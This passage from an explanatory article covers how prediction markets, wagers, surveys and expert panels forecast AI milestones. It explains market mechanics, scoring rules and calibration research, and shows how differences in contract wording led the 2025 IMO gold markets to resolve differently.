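# Public bets and retail prediction markets on near-term AI milestones

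## Markets, wagers, surveys and panels: what each one measures

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Most of the trading concerns sport and elections, but since the early 2020s people have also traded on artificial intelligence. They trade on whether an AI system will reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which company's model will top a public ranking at the end of the month, and whether AI will help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous mathematics problems, each announced with a million-dollar prize). The price of such a contract works as a forecast. Older ways to forecast the same events include wagers between two people who disagree, surveys of specialists, and panels of people who have forecast well before.

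Markets, wagers, surveys and panels all produce a percentage, or something that converts into one, but they do so in quite different ways. Some of these differences matter a good deal for a fair comparison of their accuracy.

### Four ways to collect a forecast

A contract on Kalshi or Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, trades between $0 and $1 and pays $1 if the event happens. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the standard reading, that a price of 40 cents means a 40% chance. Someone who believes the chance is 50% expects to get back 50 cents on average for every 40 cents spent, and so buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who believes it is 30% has a reason to sell. Traders are self-selected and stand to gain money, and one who stakes $1,000 influences the price far more than one who stakes $5. The result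 is a single probability that can change from minute to minute, and it can be 40% even if no trader believes the chance is 40%.

A wager has only two participants, usually named, who risk money and some reputation. Suppose Anna stakes $300 that an AI system will reach a gold-medal score by a certain date, and Ben stakes $100 that none will. If the chance of gold is *p*, Anna expects to gain 100*p* − 300(1 − *p*) dollars, which is zero when *p* is 0.75. The implied probability, at which the bet is fair, is therefore 75%. In general it is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the stake on Yes and *b* the stake on No. If both are betting to make money, Anna must think the chance is above 75% and Ben must think it is below. The stakes set only these limits on their beliefs, so Anna might think the chance is 80% or 99%.

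In an expert survey, people chosen for their knowledge of the subject state their beliefs directly, as a probability or a year. Each answer counts equally, however confident the respondent is, and the organisers usually publish the median and some measure of the spread. Respondents may get a fee, but they usually earn no more for a careful answer than for a careless one. Experts also answer questions that a trader with the same doubts would not bet on.

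Superforecasters are people whom organisers select for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, whatever their profession. A panel of them often researches a question, debates it and revises its answers before the organisers take the median. Members are paid, sometimes with prizes for accuracy, and have a track record to protect. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) both put AI questions to superforecasters and domain experts. LEAP, a recurring survey that began in 2025, also includes the public.

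These numbers are hard to compare because the forecasts are made at different times. A market keeps producing prices until the event, while a survey answer stays as it was on the day the respondent gave it. A price from the morning of a competition is a forecast of a result hours or days away, but a survey answer may be about a result several years away. The later forecast should be more accurate for that reason alone.

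### Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi

Three retail markets, meaning prediction markets open to ordinary members of the public, supply most of the prices on AI milestones.

Manifold, which Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded in December 2021, runs on play money called mana (Ṁ). According to its FAQ, new users start with Ṁ1,000, users can't convert mana into cash, and traders compete for prestige and a sense of progress. Any user can write a question, and whoever writes it later decides whether it resolves, or pays out, as Yes or No. Moderators overturn these decisions only in exceptional cases. Manifold also offered real-money betting through a currency called sweepcash until 28 March 2025, according to the background notes to a Manifold market on the site's popularity. Its prices during the 2025 IMO therefore came from play money alone. One mark of mainstream success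 in the popularity market was 100,000 monthly users, which gives some idea of the site's scale. In November 2026, *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, a Manifold market on the future stock-market value of the AI company Anthropic, had 104 traders.

People have debated for decades whether play money makes forecasts worse. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Emile Servan-Schreiber (2026) argues that it does not, citing an experiment he ran more than 20 years earlier. He has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, so he is not a neutral party. A long-time user is more critical in *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, conceding that the site has value "as a weird form of social media" but not much value otherwise.

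Polymarket, which Shayne Coplan founded in New York in 2020, takes real-money bets in USD Coin, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Its main international exchange operates outside the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for futures and similar contracts, although Americans can reach it through a VPN. The CFTC does supervise Polymarket US, a separate exchange for American users. In April 2026, Pew Research Center put monthly volume at $1.3 billion on the US exchange and $9 billion on the international one. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026) gives about $14.8 billion for the US exchange in October.

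Kalshi trades in ordinary dollars under CFTC regulation and is now the largest of the three. It handled 80.5% of the $19.46 billion traded on prediction markets in one week of September 2026, according to *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026), an article on the gambling trade site ReadWrite. Sport accounts for about 80% of everything traded on Kalshi since July 2024.

*Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, a Pew Research Center analysis by Kaitlyn Radde (2026), has the soundest recent figures for the combined size of Kalshi and Polymarket. Their monthly volume rose from $1.9 billion in May 2025, two months before the olympiad result, to $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026. The summer of 2025 was quiet for both companies. Fortune (2025) found that downloads of their apps fell by well over 90% between October 2024, just before the US presidential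 election, and June 2025.

Volume figures can far exceed the amount traders spend. Pew's spring analysis counted every contract at the $1 it would pay if correct, so a trader who spends $50 on 1,000 contracts at 5 cents each adds $1,000 to the total. Very little of that total relates to AI. Sport, politics and cryptocurrency have accounted for about 90% of trading on both exchanges since July 2024, and all other subjects make up the rest. The 2026 US midterm elections alone drew $2.7 billion, according to Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). The price on an AI milestone can come from a market with a few hundred active traders or fewer, even on an exchange that handles billions of dollars.

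### A semi-lay crowd

Most of the people on these sites are neither AI researchers nor trained forecasters. Polymarket accounts carry no real names, so nobody can check this for each trader, but surveys give a rough picture of who uses the site. Huang and Dahlke (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2026 for *Who Reports Using Polymarket?*, and 15.7% reported at least some use. The share was 19.6% among people with a high-school education or less and 12.8% among those with a university degree. Only 49% of self-described users answered a basic civics question correctly, compared with 82.5% of other respondents.

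That last gap may describe Polymarket's users. It could also arise if some respondents clicked through the survey without reading it, in which case the 15.7% is too high. SSRS's *How many Americans use prediction markets for sports* gives a narrower measure that points the same way. It puts the share of adults who trade on sporting events in prediction markets at 5%, rising to 11% among men aged 18 to 34. Even 5% is more than ten million people, far more than the number of AI researchers in the world. The companies market to this wide public, and in August 2026 the New York City Council began investigating whether Kalshi, Polymarket and two competitors used deceptive marketing, including towards young adults, according to CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets*.

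Calling these traders "lay" would still be too strong, because they choose their questions and learn from their losses, and some practise a great deal. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks. The median account made 46 trades, the average trade was worth $6.50, and the typical user finished less than $2 down. But 11% of accounts made 1,000 trades or more. Pew drew its sample from recent trades on ten busy events, which probably tilts it towards active users. Huang and Dahlke cite research attributing most of the information in Polymarket's prices to about 3% of accounts. AI questions may also attract better-informed traders, perhaps including employees of AI companies. Manifold leans further in that direction. It advertises AI among its uses, and its yearly conference has drawn well-known figures from the AI debate,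 such as Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for uninformed guessing.

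Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 over many such events. One who exaggerates to 90% will average a worse 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score as a forecaster who always says 50%.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not, and scores closer to zero are better. The log score differs from the Brier score in how much it penalizes confident mistakes. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who had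 said 0% would have a log score of minus infinity. This difference matters for AI milestones because some people have given very low probabilities to milestones that were then reached.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is valuable, but it is not enough to make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

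### The olympiad and the result of July 2025

The IMO is the leading mathematics competition for school students and has taken place almost every year since 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work on six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. The answers are written proofs worth up to seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. The cutoff for a gold medal varies with the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the contestants. According to the IMO's *Results* table, it was 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, when 72 of 630 contestants won gold.

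Contestants sat the 2025 IMO papers on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2025 results*, 2025). On 19 July Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental OpenAI model had scored 35. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the details in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025): the model had the same two sessions as the students, had no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof for OpenAI and had to agree on the score. Noam Brown, also of OpenAI, said the result had surprised many of the company's researchers.

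Google DeepMind followed on 21 July with the same score. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a Gemini model that also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. IMO coordinators graded its answers by the criteria they use for students but did not examine the system itself. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, for which only six students earned full marks (Willison, 2025). Neither model beat the best students, five of whom had perfect scores (NDTV, 2025).

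Thirty-five points was exactly the cutoff for gold, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. The previous year, two earlier DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28, one point below the gold cutoff of 29. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language for those systems, which then needed two to three days of computing.

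We cannot tell from the July 2025 mathematics olympiad alone whether the betting public foresaw AI's gold, or did so better than the experts and superforecasters. Suppose the market price was 60% and the panel median 30% on the same day. After the gold, the market would get a Brier score of 0.16 and the panel 0.49, where lower is better. But events with a true chance of 30% still happen three times in ten. Someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the market by two to one (0.6 divided by 0.3), which leaves a substantial chance that the panel is the better forecaster. Someone who expects every AI milestone to arrive early would also have scored well, without knowing anything about mathematics. It takes many outcomes to distinguish skill from luck or habitual optimism, and AI milestones are poorly suited to this because a single advance in the underlying models can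 settle many questions at once.

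## How trades become a price, and who makes them

A price, such as 60% on an AI winning olympiad gold, comes from trades, and the rules for trading differ between exchanges. Polymarket and Kalshi users trade with one another, while Manifold users trade mostly with software. On all three, the price can differ from the traders' average belief, and a small minority of accounts usually influences it more than all the others combined.

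### The order book on Polymarket and Kalshi

Polymarket and Kalshi each run an order book, a list of the prices at which people are currently willing to trade. A trader who wants to buy posts a bid, and one who wants to sell posts an offer. The orders stay in the book until someone accepts them or the trader withdraws them. Suppose the book for a contract on some AI milestone looks like this:

| Order | Price of Yes | Contracts |
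|---|---|---|
| Offer | 45 cents | 400 |
| Offer | 42 cents | 100 |
| Bid | 38 cents | 200 |
| Bid | 36 cents | 500 |

The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer, here 4 cents, is the spread. Someone who wants 300 contracts at once has to buy the 100 offered at 42 cents and another 200 at 45 cents, which costs $132, or 44 cents each. The last trade price is then 45 cents, but the midpoint between the best bid and the best remaining offer is 41.5 cents. People quote both figures as "the price", so two websites can give different probabilities for the same contract at the same time.

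Traders who think Yes is too expensive can buy No. A bid of 58 cents for No is equivalent to an offer of Yes at 42 cents, because one Yes and one No together always pay $1. When one Polymarket trader bids 42 cents for Yes and another bids 58 cents for No, the exchange uses their combined dollar to create a new pair of contracts (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *Whether Is Not When*). At resolution the dollar goes to whoever holds the winning contract, so the exchange never bets on the outcome.

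An order book needs people posting orders on both sides, which market makers do for a living. They might bid 38 cents and offer at 42, earning 4 cents whenever one trader sells to them and another buys. They lose money when a better-informed trader accepts their offer just before good news, so they widen the spread between the two prices to protect themselves. On questions that few people follow, the spread can be so wide that the midpoint means very little. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* programme therefore pays traders who keep orders in the book close to the midpoint.

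### Manifold's automated market maker

Many Manifold questions attract too few people for an order book to work well, so Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of Yes and No shares and will trade with anyone at any time. The question's creator pays for the pool through a creation fee. The program computes the price by dividing the number of No shares in the pool by the total number of shares, so a pool of 100 Yes and 100 No shares gives a price of 50%.

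Suppose someone now spends Ṁ50 on Yes, and ignore fees.

1. The program turns the Ṁ50 into 50 Yes and 50 No shares. It can always do this, because one share of each kind is worth exactly Ṁ1 at resolution.
2. It adds these shares to the pool, which now holds 150 of each.
3. It hands Yes shares to the buyer until the two numbers in the pool multiply to 10,000, as they did at the start. With 150 No shares, the pool must keep 10,000/150 = 66.7 Yes shares, so the buyer receives 83.3.
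4. The new price is 150/(150 + 66.7), or 69.2%.

The buyer has paid 60 centimes of a mana per share on average, because the price rose from 50% to 69.2% during the purchase.

*Designing Prediction Markets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the constant-product rule from the requirement that every tiny purchase happen at the current price. Let *y* and *n* be the numbers of Yes and No shares in the pool, so that the price of Yes is *n*/(*y* + *n*). Someone who spends a tiny amount *dm* on Yes should get *dm*(*y* + *n*)/*n* shares. The pool gains *dm* shares of each kind and gives the buyer their Yes shares. So *n* rises by *dm*, and *y* changes by *dm* − *dm*(*y* + *n*)/*n*, which is −*dm* · *y*/*n*. The product *yn* then changes by *y* · *dm* − *n* · *dm* · *y*/*n*, which is zero. The post acknowledges that a different price formula would lead to a different rule.

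A trade moves the price less when the pool is larger. With 1,000 shares of each kind, the same Ṁ50 would have moved the price only to 52.4%. The pool also subsidizes traders. If the answer is Yes, the 66.7 Yes shares left in the smaller pool are worth Ṁ66.7, and a third of the original Ṁ100 has gone to the buyer. Manifold warns in its FAQ that people who add mana to a pool should always expect to lose some of it.

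Manifold's current formula is slightly more general. According to its documentation for programmers, trades keep *y*^*p* · *n*^(1−*p*) constant, where *p* can differ from question to question. If *p* is 0.5, this is the square root of *yn*, and the worked example holds exactly. For other values, the price becomes *pn*/(*pn* + (1 − *p*)*y*), so when *y* and *n* are equal, the price is *p*. With *p* at 0.3, a pool of 100 and 100 opens at 30%, and spending Ṁ50 on Yes buys 111 shares and moves the price to 62.3%. Using *p* lets a creator open a question at 30% with an equal pool, and lets people add mana later without moving the price towards 50%. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* dates this design to March 2022, when it replaced a system in which later bets could change the payout on earlier ones.

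Manifold also accepts limit orders, which work like the bids and offers in an order book. The program trades past a limit order's price only after that order is filled. If another user had a large standing order to buy No at 60%, the buyer in the example would have traded with the pool until the price reached 60% and then with that user, and the price would have stayed at 60%.

### Why a price can differ from the crowd's belief

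Even with a perfect trading system, the price need not equal the traders' average belief. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) cites a 2006 result on this by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose 100 traders have $1 each. Sixty of them think an AI system has a 65% chance of winning a gold medal and 40 think it has a 5% chance, for an average of 41%. At a price of 60 cents, the optimists can buy 100 Yes contracts with their $60, and the sceptics can buy 100 No contracts at 40 cents with their $40. The orders match and everyone has run out of money, so the price stays at 60 cents, which implies a 60% chance. Real traders rarely stake everything, so the gap is usually smaller, but the price still depends on how money is distributed among traders with different opinions.

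A contract locks up money until it resolves. Suppose an event a year away has a 90% chance, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A Yes contract is then worth 90/1.04 = 86.5 cents today. A No contract is worth 10/1.04 = 9.6 cents, so nobody who believes the 90% estimate would sell Yes for less than 100 − 9.6 = 90.4 cents. Between 86.5 and 90.4 cents, traders who share that estimate have no reason to trade, and the price can be anywhere in that range.

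The effect is worse for unlikely events with distant deadlines. If a milestone has a 2% chance of happening within three years, No is worth 98/1.04³ = 87.1 cents. Yes can then trade at almost 13 cents, more than six times its true chance, and traders who know this gain nothing by correcting it. Low prices on AI milestones several years away are therefore unreliable as probabilities. The delay may also discourage exchanges from listing such questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander wonders whether Polymarket and Kalshi have the right questions. His examples of important ones include whether larger models will lead all the way to human-level AI, and he notes that some take a long time to settle.

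Interest on open positions reduces the cost of waiting for a market to resolve. Polymarket pays a "holding reward" of 4% a year in certain markets to keep long-term prices accurate, though it can change the rate. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere then loses almost nothing by waiting. According to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*, the scheme began with political and geopolitical markets, such as the 2028 US presidential election and the leadership of Russia and China. A trader in a long-term AI contract may well get no reward.

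Manifold lends users mana so they can make other bets while waiting for a market to resolve. Each day, users can borrow 1–3% of the value of their positions without interest, up to a limit, and they repay the loan when the market resolves or they sell. Loans are available only on public, ranked questions that are at least a day old and have more than ten traders.

**Fees** have a smaller effect. On both exchanges the fee per contract is a constant times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the price in dollars, and the trader who accepts an existing order pays it. Polymarket announced new fees from 20 November 2026. Under the previous schedule the constant for technology markets was 0.04, or 1 cent per contract at a price of 50 cents and about a third of a cent at 90. Kalshi's 2022 filing with its regulator, *Trading Fees*, gives a general constant of 0.07, or 1.75 cents per contract at a price of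 50 cents. Someone who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 51 cents would expect to lose money by buying it on Kalshi, so small pricing errors can persist.

**Thin trading.** Larger errors persist when there is too little money to win. In the earlier example of a Manifold pool of 100 and 100, a trader who knows that the true chance is 60% does best by buying until the price reaches 60%. This costs Ṁ22.5 and brings an expected profit of about Ṁ2. Few people would spend an evening researching the question for that. Small markets are common on the large exchanges too. The median Kalshi contract in Le's data had only 47 trades.

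**Long-shot bias.** Bettors on horse races have long paid too much for outsiders and too little for favourites, and prediction markets often show the same pattern. Proposed explanations include a taste for risk, a tendency to overestimate small chances, and trading costs. The cost of waiting also produces the bias, as the 2% example shows. A milestone that almost nobody expects can therefore trade at 5% or 10%, and if it then happens, traders appear to have forecast it better than they did.

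Manifold's users bet with play money called mana, so they can bet for fun, or to support something they would like to happen, at no financial cost. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that Manifold's markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. Traders could have profited by betting against those goals, but apparently too few wanted to. Markets on AI could have a similar problem if most of the people who trade are enthusiasts. On the other hand, users who predict well accumulate mana, which gives them more influence on later prices. In earlier comparisons reviewed in the paper, play money did about as well as real money on sport, but real money did better on some other events. The paper also cites evidence that Manifold's prices in general are well calibrated.

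### Whose trades set the price

Critics of prediction markets often object that the traders do not resemble the public. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) tests whether this matters, using records that Kalshi provided of all trading in its 2024 election markets. Of the traders, 86% were men and half were under 30. Most of the money came from strongly Democratic areas, and people who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, but Kalshi's prices still favoured Donald Trump.

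Crane and Strumpf attribute this to casual traders' small share of the volume. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas had no bearing on which way they bet. Those who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume and earned the highest returns, while those who made only one trade earned the lowest. The result supports the marginal-trader hypothesis, which is that a few active, unsentimental traders set the price no matter how biased the rest are.

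Crane and Strumpf also report that Kalshi forecast the election better than the statistical models based on polls. In the national race, large markets without tight betting limits had average Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for the models. This evidence is weaker because the markets had put Trump's chance of winning 5 to 10 points higher than the models did. Since he won, they would have scored better even if their estimates had been too high and they were just lucky. The state results add little evidence, since a candidate who does better than expected in one state usually does so in others.

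Results from smaller markets are more useful for judging AI markets. PredictIt, a small exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219 in the same race, worse than the large markets (lower is better). In 2016, under the same limit, registered Republicans there put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%, so traders' holdings still reflected their political loyalties. In 24 races for the House of Representatives, where Kalshi's contracts drew less than $250,000 in total, a poll-based model scored 0.192 and Kalshi scored 0.241. A contract on an AI benchmark with a few hundred traders probably has more in common with those House races than with the presidential one.

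Most people who trade on these exchanges lose money. The typical Polymarket user in Pew's data was down less than $2 after six weeks, but the gains are very unequal. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* (2026) describes an analysis which found that more than half of the accounts that bet on the November 2026 elections lost money, and the top 1% took 91% of the profits, about $23 million. Apart from fees and rewards, one trader's gain is another's loss. The losses reward better traders for correcting the price, which may be why prices can be accurate even though the typical trader is not.

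The most detailed study of these better traders is *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, an April 2026 working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung. It analyses $13.76 billion of trades by 1.72 million Polymarket accounts between 2023 and 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, about 3% of traders account for most of the movement towards the correct outcome, and they tend to react first to new information. LeCompte (2026), in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reports that these skilled traders and the market makers, who are 0.1% of accounts, take more than 30% of all profits. When the four researchers checked the skilled traders on data they had not used to select them, more than half no longer qualified, but the 44% who did are too many to explain by luck alone, since only 3% of all accounts qualify.

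This kind of skill seems to depend on the question. Fan and colleagues tested accounts that had traded on at least ten geopolitical questions with several deadlines each. They estimate that fewer than 2% had real skill at judging whether an event would happen, while 7–11% had real skill at judging when. Nobody has shown how many skilled traders follow AI questions. Those who do might be AI researchers, people who read every new paper, or employees trading on company secrets, and any of these would make the price more accurate. Good data on Manifold's users is scarce, so it is hard to tell whether a similar minority sets the prices there.

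### How closely prices match outcomes

These distortions wouldn't matter much if every 70-cent contract had a 70% chance of paying out. Two large studies from 2026 use different methods to test whether prices match probabilities in this way.

Le used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. The study sorts the Kalshi trades by subject, time to resolution and size, and then measures in each group how the price relates to the outcome. It does so with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The model is

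log(true odds) = *a* + *b* · log(odds implied by the price).

Prices are perfectly calibrated if *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *a* is 0 and *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap and long shots too expensive. If *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme. Le's estimates of *b* for Kalshi include the following:

| Subject | 1–2 days ahead | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
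|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices stand out for being too close to 50%. If *a* is close to 0, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution has about an 83% chance of paying out. Polymarket's political prices are also too close to 50%. Prices on sport are accurate in the last week before the event, but much less accurate more than a month ahead. With a *b* of 1.74, a 10-cent contract would pay out only about 2% of the time. In most subjects, prices were too close to 50% when the outcome was far away, which fits both long-shot bias and the cost of waiting.

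These figures are less exact than one might expect from 353 million trades, because thousands of those trades can concern the same event and so be right or wrong together. When Le accounted for this, about half of the variation in *b* between groups turned out to be noise.

More importantly for AI milestones, none of the six subjects is technology. Polymarket's technology launches fall into an "Other" category, along with celebrity news and internet jokes. Le left this category out of the comparison, although it makes up 42.5% of the markets. The results for other subjects do not necessarily apply to technology, because Le's model did poorly at predicting the figures for a subject that was not in its data. Long-dated AI contracts may well be priced too close to 50%, as most others are, but that is an informed guess.

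Fan and colleagues ask whether prices show that an event is likely or that it will happen soon. They draw on all 1.24 billion Polymarket trades up to September 2026, but their main analysis covers geopolitical events for which Polymarket listed several deadlines. For example, on 21 February 2026 a contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February traded at 20 cents, and one on a strike by the end of the year traded at 75 cents. These prices implied a 75% chance of a strike that year and, if one came that year, a 27% chance (20/75) that it would come by 28 February. The strike happened on 28 February.

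The two percentages multiply to 20%, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The log score of such a forecast therefore splits exactly into one part for *whether* the event happens and another for *when*. Fan and colleagues computed both parts for 282 sets of deadlines on every day with enough trading, and compared them with simple forecasts that used no current information about whether or when. Only about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true share could be zero. On the day before an event, the date implied by the prices was typically more than two weeks too late.

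The study also shows how a market can look accurate without giving much warning. Polymarket has advertised that its prices are on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of cases a month before resolution. But 74% of its Yes/No markets resolve No, so always answering No would be right about three times in four. Fan and colleagues looked at 193 geopolitical events that happened and had a contract trading the day before. Prices were at least 50% for only 56% of these events, compared with all 51 central-bank interest-rate decisions.

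Contracts on AI milestones usually have deadlines too, and a price of 30% on "by the end of the year" can mean that traders doubt the milestone or only that they expect it later. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Crane and Strumpf studied AI contracts, though. An olympiad gold resembles a rate decision in that everyone knows roughly when the result will come. But central banks prepare investors for their decisions, whereas the result of July 2025 surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

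## How a contract's wording decides what its price predicts

Two AI systems reached the gold cutoff at the July 2025 olympiad. Polymarket had a contract on whether an AI would win gold there by the end of that year. Struct, a website that lists Polymarket transactions, shows 929 traders and a volume of about $1 million for the contract. In the last trades it lists, a No share cost 99.9 cents, so traders still holding Yes were about to lose their whole stake even though they had been right about what AI could do.

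The contracts that people tend to group together as "AI wins IMO gold" markets had such different rules that the same result could make one pay out as Yes and another as No.

### Six contracts on one olympiad

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had nearly the same rule as Polymarket's contract. Manifold had several versions. The broadest, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, allowed any AI. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required a model that some outsiders could already use, and *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* required one that its developers had released or described in detail. The outcome of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* depended on Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had publicly given different odds on an AI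 gold.

| Contract | Condition for Yes | Volume | Outcome or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, 2025 | An AI gets a gold medal by 31 December 2025, with the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as sources | $1 million | No at 99.9 cents in the last trades |
| Kalshi, 2025 | An AI wins the gold medal before 1 January 2026, verified by the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets | $88,019 by spring 2025 | Yes at 30 cents in spring 2025 |
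| Manifold, any AI | Gold score on the 2025 problems within the students' time limits, reported by 20 August 2025 | Ṁ250,000 by early July 2025 | The July results met the conditions |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | Gold score by a model that people outside the laboratory could run before the contest | Ṁ10,000 | No, on 29 July 2025 |
| Manifold, published AI | Gold score by a model released, or described in a paper, before the contest | Ṁ1,932 | 6% soon after the olympiad |
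| Manifold, Christiano–Yudkowsky | Either man acknowledges that an AI built before the olympiad reached gold | Ṁ5 million | Yes |

Holders of Yes on Polymarket risked losing their bets because of the second half of the contract's rules. Under the first sentence, the contract pays if "any AI gets a gold medal". Under a later one, it resolves Yes if either of two named sources shows that an AI "has won the challenge/prize", but the challenge and the prize are separate from the olympiad.

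One condition of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test for AI systems, is that developers must make the AI open source before the first day of the olympiad. Yudkowsky had complained about this in an exchange quoted in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). OpenAI's model was an unreleased experiment, and Google DeepMind planned to give its own to selected testers first, so neither met the condition. The AIMO Prize, funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, is a separate competition with a top prize of $5 million, and the laboratories' July scores did not come from it. *AIMO Remarks* (Frieder, 2025) describes the competition as one of the largest ever held on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests.

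The phrase "gets a gold medal" would have caused trouble in a contract because only students receive medals, and the press coverage added to the problem. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* called the AI golds unofficial. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) described them as the first AI results to pass the gold-medal threshold. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that DeepMind had earned "a gold medal score", Dawn (2025) reported. According to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad*, the IMO could not verify OpenAI's score because OpenAI had not entered and had worked on the problems by itself.

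Manifold's broadest market avoided most of this. It had 294 traders by early July, and its rules specified a score instead of a medal. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language and use any amount of computing power, but it had to keep to the students' time limits. It could not search the internet or have seen the problems in training. Reliable publications had to report the result within a month, which allowed time for the news to come out but not for companies to train new models on the published solutions. A shorter deadline could have passed before companies announced their results, since the IMO had asked those working with it to wait until 28 July.

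Even these rules did not cover whether an AI could submit many proofs and get credit if any of them was correct. When one trader asked about this, another replied that it would be fine for formal proofs, which a computer can check, but impractical for ordinary ones, because nobody would grade them all.

Changing a single condition could also reverse the answer. Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* had almost the same rules but required the AI to match the best student. Its price was 28% in February 2025. Both gold-level models scored seven points below the best students.

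### Who decides the outcome

On Manifold, a market's creator normally decides how it resolves, which can take considerable judgement. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on new competition problems, had tried the publicly available models on the 2025 olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* considered the results fairly good and noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one problem when given four attempts. But none of these models came near gold, and the creator of the market on publicly accessible models resolved it No on 29 July.

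Another user objected because researchers had just reported gold-level answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, combined with a program that prompted it repeatedly, and more such results might follow if the creator waited. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints, and that people who know the solutions can easily nudge a model towards them. The creator also promised to pay Yes bettors twice their potential winnings if someone found a prompting method that took one of the existing models to gold in 2025 and to gold or nearly gold in 2026.

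That is a reasonable defence of the decision, but a different creator could have waited a month. Traders in the market on published models similarly argued about whether an old model still counts as old when someone adds a program written after the contest. The price was 6%, so most of them evidently thought the new result would not count.

The Christiano–Yudkowsky market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was much larger, and Manifold's staff took over its management. Its rule was short, so traders had to guess what the two men would accept. Months before the contest, some argued that a gold score on the 2024 problems should be enough if the AI had never seen them. A trader who disagreed bought Ṁ10,000 of No. Others worried that a model trained in the autumn of 2025 would have seen the new solutions, and that the outcome would then depend on whether Christiano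 or Yudkowsky considered the test fair.

Christiano settled the first question in a comment, saying that he would go only by the 2025 olympiad. He later published a much longer set of conditions for conceding:

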